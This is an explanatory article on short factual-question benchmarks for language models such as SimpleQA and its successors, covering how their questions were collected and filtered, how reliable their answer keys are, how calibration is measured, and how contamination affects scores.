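# Short factual question benchmarks for language models: how they are built, why scores were low, and whether stated confidence can be trusted

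## What short factual question tests measure

Short-form factuality is how often a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, correctly answers brief questions that each have one answer anyone can check. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to compare models. The best known is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2024. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. Another is about which American television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, and the answer is KVOS-TV.

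Each response is graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, illustrates the grades with the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is Wout Weghorst. A response that names him is correct, even if it adds the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, because the addition contradicts the reference answer even though it is hedged. A model that says it doesn't know, or tells the user to look the match up online, has abstained, and its response is graded "not attempted".

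### Why the questions are short

Many questions people ask chatbots need a longer answer than a name or a date, and long answers are expensive to check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three AI systems write short biographies of 183 people, then paid freelancers to compare the text with Wikipedia. Each system's biographies averaged between 110 and 155 words and contained an average of 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking one biography cost about $4, so checking the 6,500 that the team went on to study would have cost about $26,000. Checkers could not save time by passing or failing whole sentences, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

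Min and colleagues avoided the expense by using an automated checker whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. But their score is the share of a model's stated facts that are right, so a model can raise it by stating fewer facts. A short question prevents this because the question's writer decides which fact the model must supply.

Wei and colleagues therefore restricted SimpleQA to questions with a single short answer. They say this makes factuality much easier to measure but leaves open whether a model that does well on one-line answers will also stay accurate through several paragraphs. The biographies give some reason to doubt that it will. In all three systems, later facts were wrong more often than facts near the beginning, a pattern that one-line answers are too short to show. Min and colleagues suggest that the opening facts, such as nationality and profession,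 are the ones training text repeats most, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

### Answering from memory

During training, a language model processes an enormous amount of text while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters. These numbers come to encode some of the facts in the text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, without a search engine or a document supplied with the question.

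Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared this to a closed-book exam, where students must rely on what they have memorised. They trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer trivia questions without consulting any source. The smallest version, with 220 million parameters, answered 29.1% of the questions correctly on the official test, and the largest, with about 11 billion, answered 50.1%. So the weights held usable facts, and bigger models held more of them. The paper also mentions in passing that when the model was unsure, it produced realistic-looking answers that were false. Such output is usually called "hallucination", and measuring it has since become a large part of these benchmarks' purpose.

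Researchers normally run short-answer tests with search switched off because they want to measure what a model can recall from memory. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, reports that models get nearly everything right once they have tools. Search also narrows the differences between models. In *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B were 42.4 points apart when answering from memory and 9.3 points apart when both could read retrieved documents, so most of the original gap came from differences in recall.

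Testing how well a model searches requires harder questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factuality tests from Google, has a separate set of questions for this, which often require the model to chain several facts together. For instance, a question about where John Lennon was born might become one about where Yoko Ono's spouse was born.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why recall matters even though most chatbots can now search the web. A model that can recall a fact can skip a slow and costly search, and a model needs some background knowledge to search well, for example to recognise what an acronym in the user's question stands for. The paper adds that a model that misjudges its own knowledge will search unnecessarily and fail to search when it should.

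These arguments are sensible, but recall and search ability seem only loosely related in practice. In the FACTS results of December 2025, GPT-4.1 answered 51.5% of the memory questions and 64.6% of the search questions, while Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% and 73.2%. A closed-book score is therefore rather weak evidence of how well a model will do with a browser, though it is good evidence of what the model can recall.

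### From TriviaQA to SimpleQA

Two collections were used for this purpose before SimpleQA, though neither began as a test of memory. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) gathered about 95,000 questions and answers from trivia and quiz-league websites. A typical question asks which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009. It was meant as a reading test, so the program received documents with each question and had to find the answer in them. The better of the paper's two main systems scored 40%, compared with about 80% for a human reader.

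*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used real, anonymised Google search queries and had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages. The public release has more than 300,000 training examples. Roberts and colleagues used the questions from both collections in their closed-book experiments, without the documents.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-3, the OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), correctly answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions from memory with no special training for the task, and 71.2% when the prompt included sample questions with their answers. In April 2023, Wang, Cheng and colleagues put about 5,000 questions from the two collections to GPT-4 and judged the replies by hand (*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, 2023). GPT-4 got 90.2% right on TriviaQA and 78.8% on Natural Questions.

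At that level a benchmark is saturated, meaning it is no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. Good models differ on few of the questions, and some of the remaining "errors" come from the benchmark rather than the models. Roberts and colleagues had already seen this on Natural Questions, where they checked 150 answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. In the other cases the model had worded the right answer differently, given a correct answer that the annotators had not listed, or faced a question with no fixed answer, such as who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland is.

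OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the saturation of both older benchmarks as the reason for building a harder one. Its questions cover science and technology, politics, art, geography, television and many other subjects, and the question writers kept only those that at least one existing OpenAI model had got wrong. Each question also had to have one indisputable answer that would not change with time, which rules out questions like the Northern Ireland one. The test is cheap to run because its questions are short, and because there are 4,326 of them, the total score varies little by chance from one run to the next.

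SimpleQA soon became a standard test in the industry, and other groups built on it or around it:

- Chinese SimpleQA, which a team at Alibaba published in November 2024, has 3,000 questions in Chinese on six broad topics, one of them Chinese culture.
- SimpleQA Verified, from Google in September 2025, cuts the original down to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates and questions with wrong or disputed reference answers.
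- AA-Omniscience, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its main score deducts points for wrong answers.
- FACTS Parametric, the memory test in Google's FACTS suite of December 2025, has 2,104 questions on matters that many users have shown interest in, all with answers in Wikipedia.

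At launch, the best models scored below half on SimpleQA (42.7%) and AA-Omniscience (39%), but above half on the other three tests. The best models now score well above half. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answering 79% of questions correctly.

### Knowing, and knowing what one knows

A short factual question test measures how much a model knows, where "knows" means only that it gives the right answer when asked. It can also measure whether the model "knows what it knows", in OpenAI's phrase, meaning whether it can tell which questions it will get right. SimpleQA's launch results show how much a model's performance on the two can differ.

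| Model, on SimpleQA at launch | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it attempted almost all of them, and most of its answers were false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third of the questions, so a user who relied on it would have met far fewer false answers. Ranking the models only by their share of correct answers puts GPT-4o first and misses this difference. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and declines those for which it is not confident of the answer.

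Abstention reveals little about how confident a model is, since a model either answers or doesn't. Testers can learn more by asking the model for its best guess and a percentage for how likely the guess is to be right. These percentages are useful only if they match how often the guesses are correct, a property called calibration. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of the hundred days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because one day's weather can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong. Likewise, of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches a confidence of 75%, three in four are correct.

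Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A model that gets only one question in ten right is perfectly calibrated if it gives each answer a 10% chance of being correct. If a model gets eight in ten right but states complete certainty every time, it is badly calibrated, and users can't tell from its stated confidence which answers to check.

Short questions are well suited to testing whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When the answer is one name or date, it is clear what the confidence percentage refers to, whereas a single percentage for a biography containing thirty facts could mean several things. A large set of questions provides enough answers at each confidence level to count how many are correct. Hard questions also help, because a model that is nearly always right makes few mistakes that can be used to check whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

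## Collecting questions that models get wrong

Writers can't be sure in advance that a question will be hard for a model, because a model trained on much of the web may correctly answer questions that few people can. SimpleQA and its successors therefore tested candidate questions on existing models and kept those that at least one model answered wrongly. This method, called adversarial collection, reliably produces hard tests, but scores on the finished test also depend on which models did the filtering and how many of them had to fail.

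### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions. A trainer began by writing a question and a reference answer, with a link to a web page that supported the answer.

Whether a question had a single, indisputable answer often depended on its wording. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, to which "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct answers. The trainer had to ask which city they met in, or which company. Similarly, trainers had to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date", because otherwise it would be unclear whether a year alone was enough.

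Some questions also had to specify a point in time so that their answers would not change. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* may change with each new season, so a question about him had to name a season, such as Season 13. Trainers could not just add "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought that would make the set contrived. Every question had to be answerable by 31 December 2023, so that the comparison would be fair between models whose training text ran at least to that date.

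The trainer then read responses to the question from four OpenAI models and marked each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. The trainer could keep the question only if at least one response was incorrect, and otherwise had to write a new one. For most of the project, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4 with different release dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. This let some easier questions through, because GPT-3.5 gets questions wrong that GPT-4 gets right, and it made the set more useful for comparing small models.

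Declining to answer did not count as a mistake. If all four models declined, the question was out, however hard it was, while a single false answer was enough to let a question in. SimpleQA is therefore a collection of questions that drew false answers, which is not quite the same as a collection of questions that models can't answer, and the difference also affects measurements of calibration. (OpenAI's announcement describes the condition a little more loosely, as one that "most questions" had to meet.)

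While trainers wrote the questions, ChatGPT checked them for missing units, answers that might change and multiple possible answers, and OpenAI sent back any with these problems for revision. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had one indisputable answer that would not change. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer raised no objection, and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

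### What the filter does to accuracy

A filter of this kind lowers a model's accuracy without changing what the model knows. An invented example shows by how much.

Take a pool of 10,000 candidate questions. On 7,000 of them a model is right 95% of the time, because it knows the facts and only occasionally slips. On the other 3,000 it is right 20% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole pool is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725, or 72.5%.

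Now let the model try each question four times, independently, and keep the question if at least one try is wrong. A question that the model gets right with probability *p* survives with probability 1 − *p*⁴. For the well-known facts this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.55%, so about 1,300 of the 7,000 questions remain. For the little-known facts it is 1 − 0.20⁴, or 99.84%, so almost all of the 3,000 remain. Well-known facts made up 70% of the pool, but they make up only 30% of what is left. If the model now takes the test afresh, its expected accuracy is

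(0.70 × 0.1855 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.9984 × 0.20) ÷ (0.70 × 0.1855 + 0.30 × 0.9984) ≈ 0.427, or 42.7%.

A model that answers most questions in the pool correctly scores below half on the test, and the 30-point difference comes entirely from how the test questions were selected.

The model's average accuracy on the kept questions would be only 36% on the four tries used for filtering, but it would probably be higher when the model takes the test again. Questions about facts the model knows well were kept only because it slipped, and it will probably not repeat those slips.

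The example is simplified, since real questions don't fall into two groups and four versions of GPT-4 are not four independent tries. Related models tend to get the same questions right or wrong. If the four always succeeded or failed together, four tries would be equivalent to one, fewer well-known facts would pass the filter, and fresh accuracy on the kept set would fall to about 29.5%. The true effect on SimpleQA is unknown because Wei and colleagues report no scores for the questions that the filter rejected.

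While making SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues took a cleaned set of 1,073 questions and discarded those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, which left 1,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no part in the filtering, had an F-score of 58.4% before the questions were removed and 55.6% afterward. (The F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones.) This is roughly the drop one would expect if Gemini 2.5 Pro had known the answers to nearly all of the 73 discarded questions.

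### Which models the filter hurts most

Suppose a second model is as knowledgeable as the one in the example, with 72.5% accuracy on the pool, but the gaps in its knowledge are unrelated to the gaps in the first model's. Because the filter used only the first model's answers, the second model still scores 72.5% on the kept questions, while the first scores 42.7%. Anyone comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the second model is far more knowledgeable.

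If both models lack the same facts, perhaps because those facts are rare in all training text, both scores fall to 42.7% and the comparison is fair. Real pairs of models are somewhere in between. Filtering can lower scores most for the models used to do it, followed by their close relatives, which are likely to share much of their training data.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models in turn, removing the items that simple classifiers could get right using that model's internal representations. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models. On one dataset, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with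 one of the strongest models.

The models' ranking also changed with the filter. A model tested on data filtered with its own pretrained base almost always fell several places, and it never rose.

Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written specifically to fool a model, which is closer to what OpenAI's trainers did. One such dataset came in rounds, and its writers aimed the second and third rounds at a model called RoBERTa-large. Most models did no better than guessing on these rounds, but RoBERTa-large did markedly worse than guessing. All of this evidence comes from small models on classification and reading tasks, so the size of the handicap may differ on SimpleQA, but there is little reason to think it would become an advantage.

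By that reasoning, GPT-4o should have been at a disadvantage on SimpleQA because it belongs to the GPT-4 family. Wei and colleagues saw this problem and used Anthropic's Claude models as a check. If the trainers had only collected gaps peculiar to OpenAI's models, Claude models should have scored fairly well, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about nine points below GPT-4o, and Claude 3 Opus scored lower still, at 23.5%. Wei and colleagues concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for frontier models in general.

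Claude's habit of declining questions may partly explain its low scores, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have scored below half even if it had answered every question. It was right on only 44.5% of the questions it attempted, and it would probably have done worse on the ones it chose to skip. The check therefore shows that the set is hard for models other than OpenAI's.

SimpleQA's filter may not have disadvantaged all models equally. GPT-4o was right on 38.0% of the questions it attempted, a lower share than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude may have skipped questions it would have got wrong, or the filter may have removed questions that GPT-4o could answer while leaving in some that Claude could answer. Only scores on the unfiltered pool could distinguish between these explanations. Comparisons on SimpleQA between OpenAI's GPT-4 models and other companies' models therefore need some allowance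 for the filter, though the size of its effect is unknown.

Adversarial filters also collect bad questions along with hard ones. Phang and colleagues found that the items left after filtering were disproportionately those on which human annotators had disagreed about the right label. If the reference answer to a short factual question is wrong, a model that gives the true answer appears to have made a mistake, so the question nearly always passes the filter. In the invented pool, where the filter keeps 43% of the questions, the proportion with faulty reference answers would more than double. The second trainer, who came in after the filter, is therefore essential to the procedure.

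### What the writers' incentives did to SimpleQA

The conditions for a SimpleQA question apply to each question separately, so they don't prevent a trainer from writing the same question about a different town.

Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when municipalities in Colombia were founded. Examples include the full founding date of Tipacoque (28 November 1968) and the founding years of Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840). They also found eight questions about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about which episode of the cartoon *South Park* an event happens in. They blame the repetition on "misaligned" incentives and suspect that the same person wrote many of the near-copies, but OpenAI's release doesn't identify the writers, so nobody outside the company can confirm this.

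The explanation is plausible because the rules reward reusing a formula. A trainer needs a question that at least one of four models gets wrong, with a single answer that will never change and web pages to support it. Finding the first may take several attempts, but once a question about the founding date of one Colombian municipality has worked, the same question about another will probably work too, and the trainer only has to change the name. Founding dates also fit the format very well. SimpleQA as a whole leans toward similar questions. About a third of its answers are dates, and Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions.

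The 119 questions make up 2.7% of the set, so a model whose training happened to include a good list of Colombian municipalities could gain up to 2.7 points over a rival that knew just as much about everything else. That is more than half the 4.5-point gap between OpenAI's two best models at launch, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The repetition also makes the score less precise than the number of questions suggests, because a model that misses one of these dates will probably miss most of the others.

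### Starting from what people want to know

Google's FACTS Parametric avoids this problem by taking its subjects from users. Some of its questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas) or one about who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Popular subjects tend to be easy, though, so Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent topics among those that qualified. The questions are closer to what people actually ask than a list of founding dates, but they are not a typical sample.

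Cheng and colleagues required Wikipedia support for every answer because developers very probably include Wikipedia in their models' training text. A model that misses one of these questions therefore likely encountered the fact but failed to retain or recall it. The same can't be assumed for SimpleQA questions that rest on obscure websites.

The questions passed through these steps:

1. Language models screened the initial questions for the usual conditions, such as a single fact and a stable answer. Yes-or-no questions were out because a model can guess them.
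2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to a search engine, drafted an answer to each question. The team kept the question if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the draft.
3. Five open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, answered from memory. The team kept only the questions on which all five disagreed with Gemini's draft.
4. Three human annotators checked each question and answer against the web, looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact, and corrected or rejected the pair where necessary.

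The third step uses open-weight models in direct response to the unfairness that Phang and colleagues described. Google meant to rank models that companies offer only as a paid service, and it used none of these to choose the questions, so the filter did not single out any of them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, drafted the answers. If a draft was wrong and an open-weight model gave the true answer, the filter counted the true answer as a mistake. The annotators had to catch such cases with the draft in front of them, which may make errors easier to overlook than in SimpleQA's procedure, where the second trainer answered from scratch. Gemini 3 Pro (76.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (63.2%) then scored highest on the finished test. Better recall is a simpler explanation for this than Gemini 2.5 Pro's role in drafting the answers, because that model also led when Haas and colleagues tested it on the original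 SimpleQA, which OpenAI built.

### Letting a model write the questions

In Chinese SimpleQA, a language model wrote the questions as well. It worked from passages in Wikipedia, the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike and similar sources, and from examples that people had written for each category. A second model criticised each question, and the first rewrote it until it met the criteria. The criteria are close to SimpleQA's, but some Chinese topics make them hard to meet. A question can't ask who wrote the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, because opinions differ. It also can't ask what year the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen came to the throne, an example from the first version of He and colleagues' paper, because he did so twice, in 1435 and 1457.

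The team started with 10,000 pairs of questions and answers. Automated checks, including a comparison with Google and Bing search results, removed about 2,840. The difficulty filter removed another 3,690 that all five of its models answered correctly. Two annotators then researched each remaining question separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and about 3,000 questions remained. The first version of the paper gives the same counts but names four filtering models instead of five and puts the difficulty filter before the other automated checks, so the figures are best treated as approximate. In either version, the filter removed more than a third of the questions it received.

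SimpleQA, Chinese SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric use filters that sound similar but differ greatly in strictness. The comparison below applies each rule to the invented pool of 10,000 questions, again assuming independent tries by a single model.

| Rule | Share of pool kept | Accuracy on a fresh try |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 72.5% |
| Keep if at least one of four tries is wrong (SimpleQA) | 42.9% | 42.7% |
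| Keep if at least one of five tries is wrong (Chinese SimpleQA) | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Keep only if all five tries are wrong (FACTS Parametric) | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Adding a fifth try to SimpleQA's rule makes the test slightly easier, because the model has one more chance to get a fact it knows wrong. The rule in FACTS Parametric removes almost everything the model knows. Yet the best models scored well above 20% on FACTS Parametric, higher than any model scored on SimpleQA at its launch. The table assumes that the tested model resembles the filtering models, but a model that knows much more than the five open-weight ones will easily answer many of the questions they missed. The difficulty of a filtered test therefore depends at least as much on which models did the filtering as on how many had to fail.

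The strongest argument for Chinese SimpleQA is its coverage of Chinese topics. On its 323 questions about Chinese culture, Doubao-pro-32k, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, had an F-score of 61.8%, against 45.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 39.4% for GPT-4o. On natural science, o1-preview was slightly ahead of Doubao, at 72.3% to 70.4%. An English test built from English-language sources would be unlikely to reveal such a gap, so SimpleQA rankings are not a reliable guide to which model knows most about China.

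AA-Omniscience has the most automated process for collecting questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions useful to professionals instead of trivia, and chose six broad fields that together account for 44% of American wages. They gathered authoritative, up-to-date sources on each of the 42 topics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 then extracted facts from the sources, turned them into questions, and filtered and revised them. People were needed only for review. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

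Much of the revision fixes the same kind of vagueness that OpenAI's trainers had to avoid. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases fit, so the agent narrowed the question to one that the Privy Council decided in 2020. Another draft asked what error occurs in "the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone with the source page open. The revised version describes the JavaScript operation itself. Some drafts could not be fixed, such as one that asked on what date the documentation for Python 3.13 was last modified. That question has an exact answer, but it doesn't test knowledge of Python.

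To make sure the questions were hard, Jackson and colleagues tried them on models from many leading laboratories. They don't state how many models had to fail, so readers can't estimate the filter's effect. Using models from many companies should at least keep the filter from lowering only one company's scores.

The agent works faster than hired writers and can cover more fields. It can add a new field or update an old one whenever sources exist. It also has no quota to meet, so it has less reason to produce many similar questions, such as those about Colombian municipalities, though it still needs a filter for them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a single model, GPT-5, wrote every question. If its phrasing makes the questions easier for GPT-5 and related models to answer, those models' scores could overstate their knowledge.

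Other researchers have looked for this effect, known as self-bias. *Silencer* (2025) compared models' results on benchmarks generated by different models, and found self-bias in tests of mathematical reasoning and language understanding. It attributes the bias to several causes, including a model's bias toward its own style. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) proposes measuring self-bias by comparing a model's rank on its own test with its rank on other models' tests. This doesn't require a perfectly neutral test, but the measure is only relative, because the other models may be biased too.

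How far this applies to AA-Omniscience is uncertain. GPT-5 wrote the questions using facts from source documents, so the answers did not have to be things it already knew. This removes one obvious source of bias in its favour. At launch, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, and Claude 4.1 Opus had 36%. A large advantage from writing the questions would probably have given GPT-5 a clear lead. The figures could easily hide an advantage of two or three points, which would be enough to change the order at the top. Jackson and colleagues suggest having several companies' models write the questions in future.

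Artificial Analysis has since reduced the benchmark from 6,000 questions to 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For version 1.1, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy, as the original filter did, so the rise from 39% in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2's 79% in December 2026 probably understates the improvement.

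## Checking the answer key and keeping the test usable

Two trainers had to agree on every SimpleQA answer, but both could still make the same mistake or overlook a second correct answer. Wei and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 questions at random from the finished set and had a third trainer answer them. An autograder (a ChatGPT model prompted to compare each answer with the reference) marked 94.4% of the third trainer's answers correct. The team then read the other 56 to find out what had gone wrong.

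| What went wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| The autograder rejected an answer that was right | 15 |
| The trainer left out part of the answer, such as the month | 7 |
| The trainer's answer contradicted the trainer's own source | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |

Only the 28 faulty questions are errors in SimpleQA itself. They make up 2.8% of the sample, so Wei and colleagues estimate that the whole set has an error rate of around 3%.

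Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as those that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Others had answers that differ between reputable websites. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Some questions had more than one correct answer, such as one asking what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, since it was shown in both 2014 and 2015.

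The audit's sample of 1,000 gives only a rough estimate. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%, or roughly 85 to 175 of the 4,326 questions.

The audit may also have missed some faults. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes the autograder never accepted a wrong answer as a match. The third trainer also searched the same web as the other two, so a wrong date on Wikipedia, which is a source for about four-fifths of the questions, could easily mislead all three. And when a question has two right answers, the third trainer may happen to give the one in the answer key, so the audit would not detect the problem.

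### What a 3% error rate does to scores

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every fact will score about 97%. It may score slightly higher, because when a question has two right answers, it will sometimes give the one in the answer key.

A 3% error rate in the answer key hardly mattered for the models of 2024. A model that knows 40% of the facts loses 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 points to faulty reference answers, and only about one in fifty of its answers marked wrong is correct. A model that knows 95% of the facts scores 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92.2%. Of the 7.8 points it misses, nearly 2.9 come from the answer key, so more than a third of its answers marked wrong are correct. Errors in the key also distort measurements of calibration, because the model may be rightly confident in answers that are marked wrong.

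A closed-book score well above 97% would be suspicious, because a model could only get it by reproducing many of the wrong answers in the key. It might have learned them from the web pages the trainers used or from the key itself.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified by cutting the original set in stages. They did the work themselves, without hired annotators, and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each stage.

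| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions too close in meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions too close in wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' choices about AI crawling | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
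| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that three leading models all solved | 1,000 | 55.6% |

**Repetition.** The rule that no two questions could share a source page removed more than a quarter of the set. To find near-copies from different pages, the team used a model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two questions counted as too alike if their similarity was above 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. This test flagged the questions about Colombian municipalities, and the team kept the one about Tipacoque and removed those about Motavita and Turbo. Another test compared the questions' wording, giving rare words more weight than common ones,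 and the team reviewed the closest matches by hand. This test found the questions about *South Park* episodes and Indian transport offices.

When choosing among several questions for one place, the team preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. The selection therefore favored harder questions from the first stage on, before the final stage, whose stated purpose was difficulty.

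Haas and colleagues then removed another 809 questions because their source pages belonged to publishers that had restricted Google, OpenAI or Anthropic from crawling their sites for AI training. Websites can set these limits in a file called robots.txt. Facts this obscure may appear on only a handful of sites, so a developer that respects a publisher's limits may have no other chance to train on them. Removing the questions makes the test fairer to such developers, but it also tilts the set towards facts from sites that don't restrict these crawlers.

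About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates and a quarter are people, so a model that is poor at dates loses many points for one weakness. To balance the set, the team removed questions from the most common answer types, then from the most common topics, again keeping the hardest ones. In the finished set, 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people and 19% are numbers, according to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that runs the test on new models.

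**Conflicting sources.** The team looked for disagreements using models with web search and the original source pages. It corrected reference answers where it could and removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers. It removed another 44 questions with numeric answers because the sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%.

These 145 removals are 12% of the 1,218 questions examined, about four times the 2.8% error rate in OpenAI's audit. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier stages favoured questions that three good models all missed, and a faulty reference answer is one reason all three might miss. But a 2.8% error rate implies about 121 faulty questions in all of SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues removed more than that from just over a quarter of it. By their standard, at least 3.4% of SimpleQA's questions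 are faulty, even if none of the other 3,108 are.

For the numeric questions that remained, the team added an acceptable range to the reference answer. For example, the correct number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change removed no questions but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points, which suggests that a fair number of its near-exact figures had been marked wrong under the old key.

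### How the average stayed the same

The first five cuts removed 72% of the questions but changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by only 1.1 points. Correcting the answer key then raised the score by 4.4 points, from 54.0% to 58.4%, because the model no longer lost marks for true answers.

Most of that gain disappeared when Haas and colleagues made a final cut for difficulty to leave future models as much room to improve as SimpleQA had. Across the 13 models they tested, F-scores on the two versions differ by an average of about 0.3 points.

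SimpleQA's errors did affect scores, but SimpleQA Verified is also harder, which offset the effect of correcting them. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 58.4% if the filtering had stopped at 1,073 questions, and less than 55.6% if only the hardest 800 had been kept. The average level of scores on SimpleQA Verified therefore depends partly on where the filtering stopped. Differences between models are more informative, though the filtering affects those too.

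GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4's was 4.0 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4's was 4.4 points lower. These were the only statistically significant falls. GPT-4o was one of the filtering models, and the two Claude models are successors to another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Phang and colleagues' work on adversarial filtering would predict this pattern. The fit is imperfect, because scores for the relatives of the remaining filtering model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed little, with Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining half a point and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 1.4. The gap between GPT-4o and a Gemini model will probably be a few points wider on the newer test.

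The smaller set also gives less precise scores. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 3 points either way with 1,000 questions and 1.5 points with 4,326, assuming the questions are unrelated. Some of SimpleQA's questions are related, so its actual advantage in precision is smaller.

### When the answers reach the training data

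OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions and answers together, so anyone can run the test and check the key, as Google's team did. But the questions or answers can also end up in the training data for later models, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on the answers can then repeat them when it takes the test.

Contamination is especially hard to recognise on a test of factual recall. In mathematics, researchers can write new problems of the same kind and see whether a model's score drops. If it does, the model had probably memorised the old ones. On a test like SimpleQA, however, a model is meant to have memorised the facts. If it correctly gives the year in which Motavita was founded, the answer doesn't show whether it learned this from an encyclopaedia or from the answer key. Researchers can tell only by asking about other facts of similar obscurity, which the model has some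 chance of knowing if it learned from the encyclopaedia but not if it learned from the answer key.

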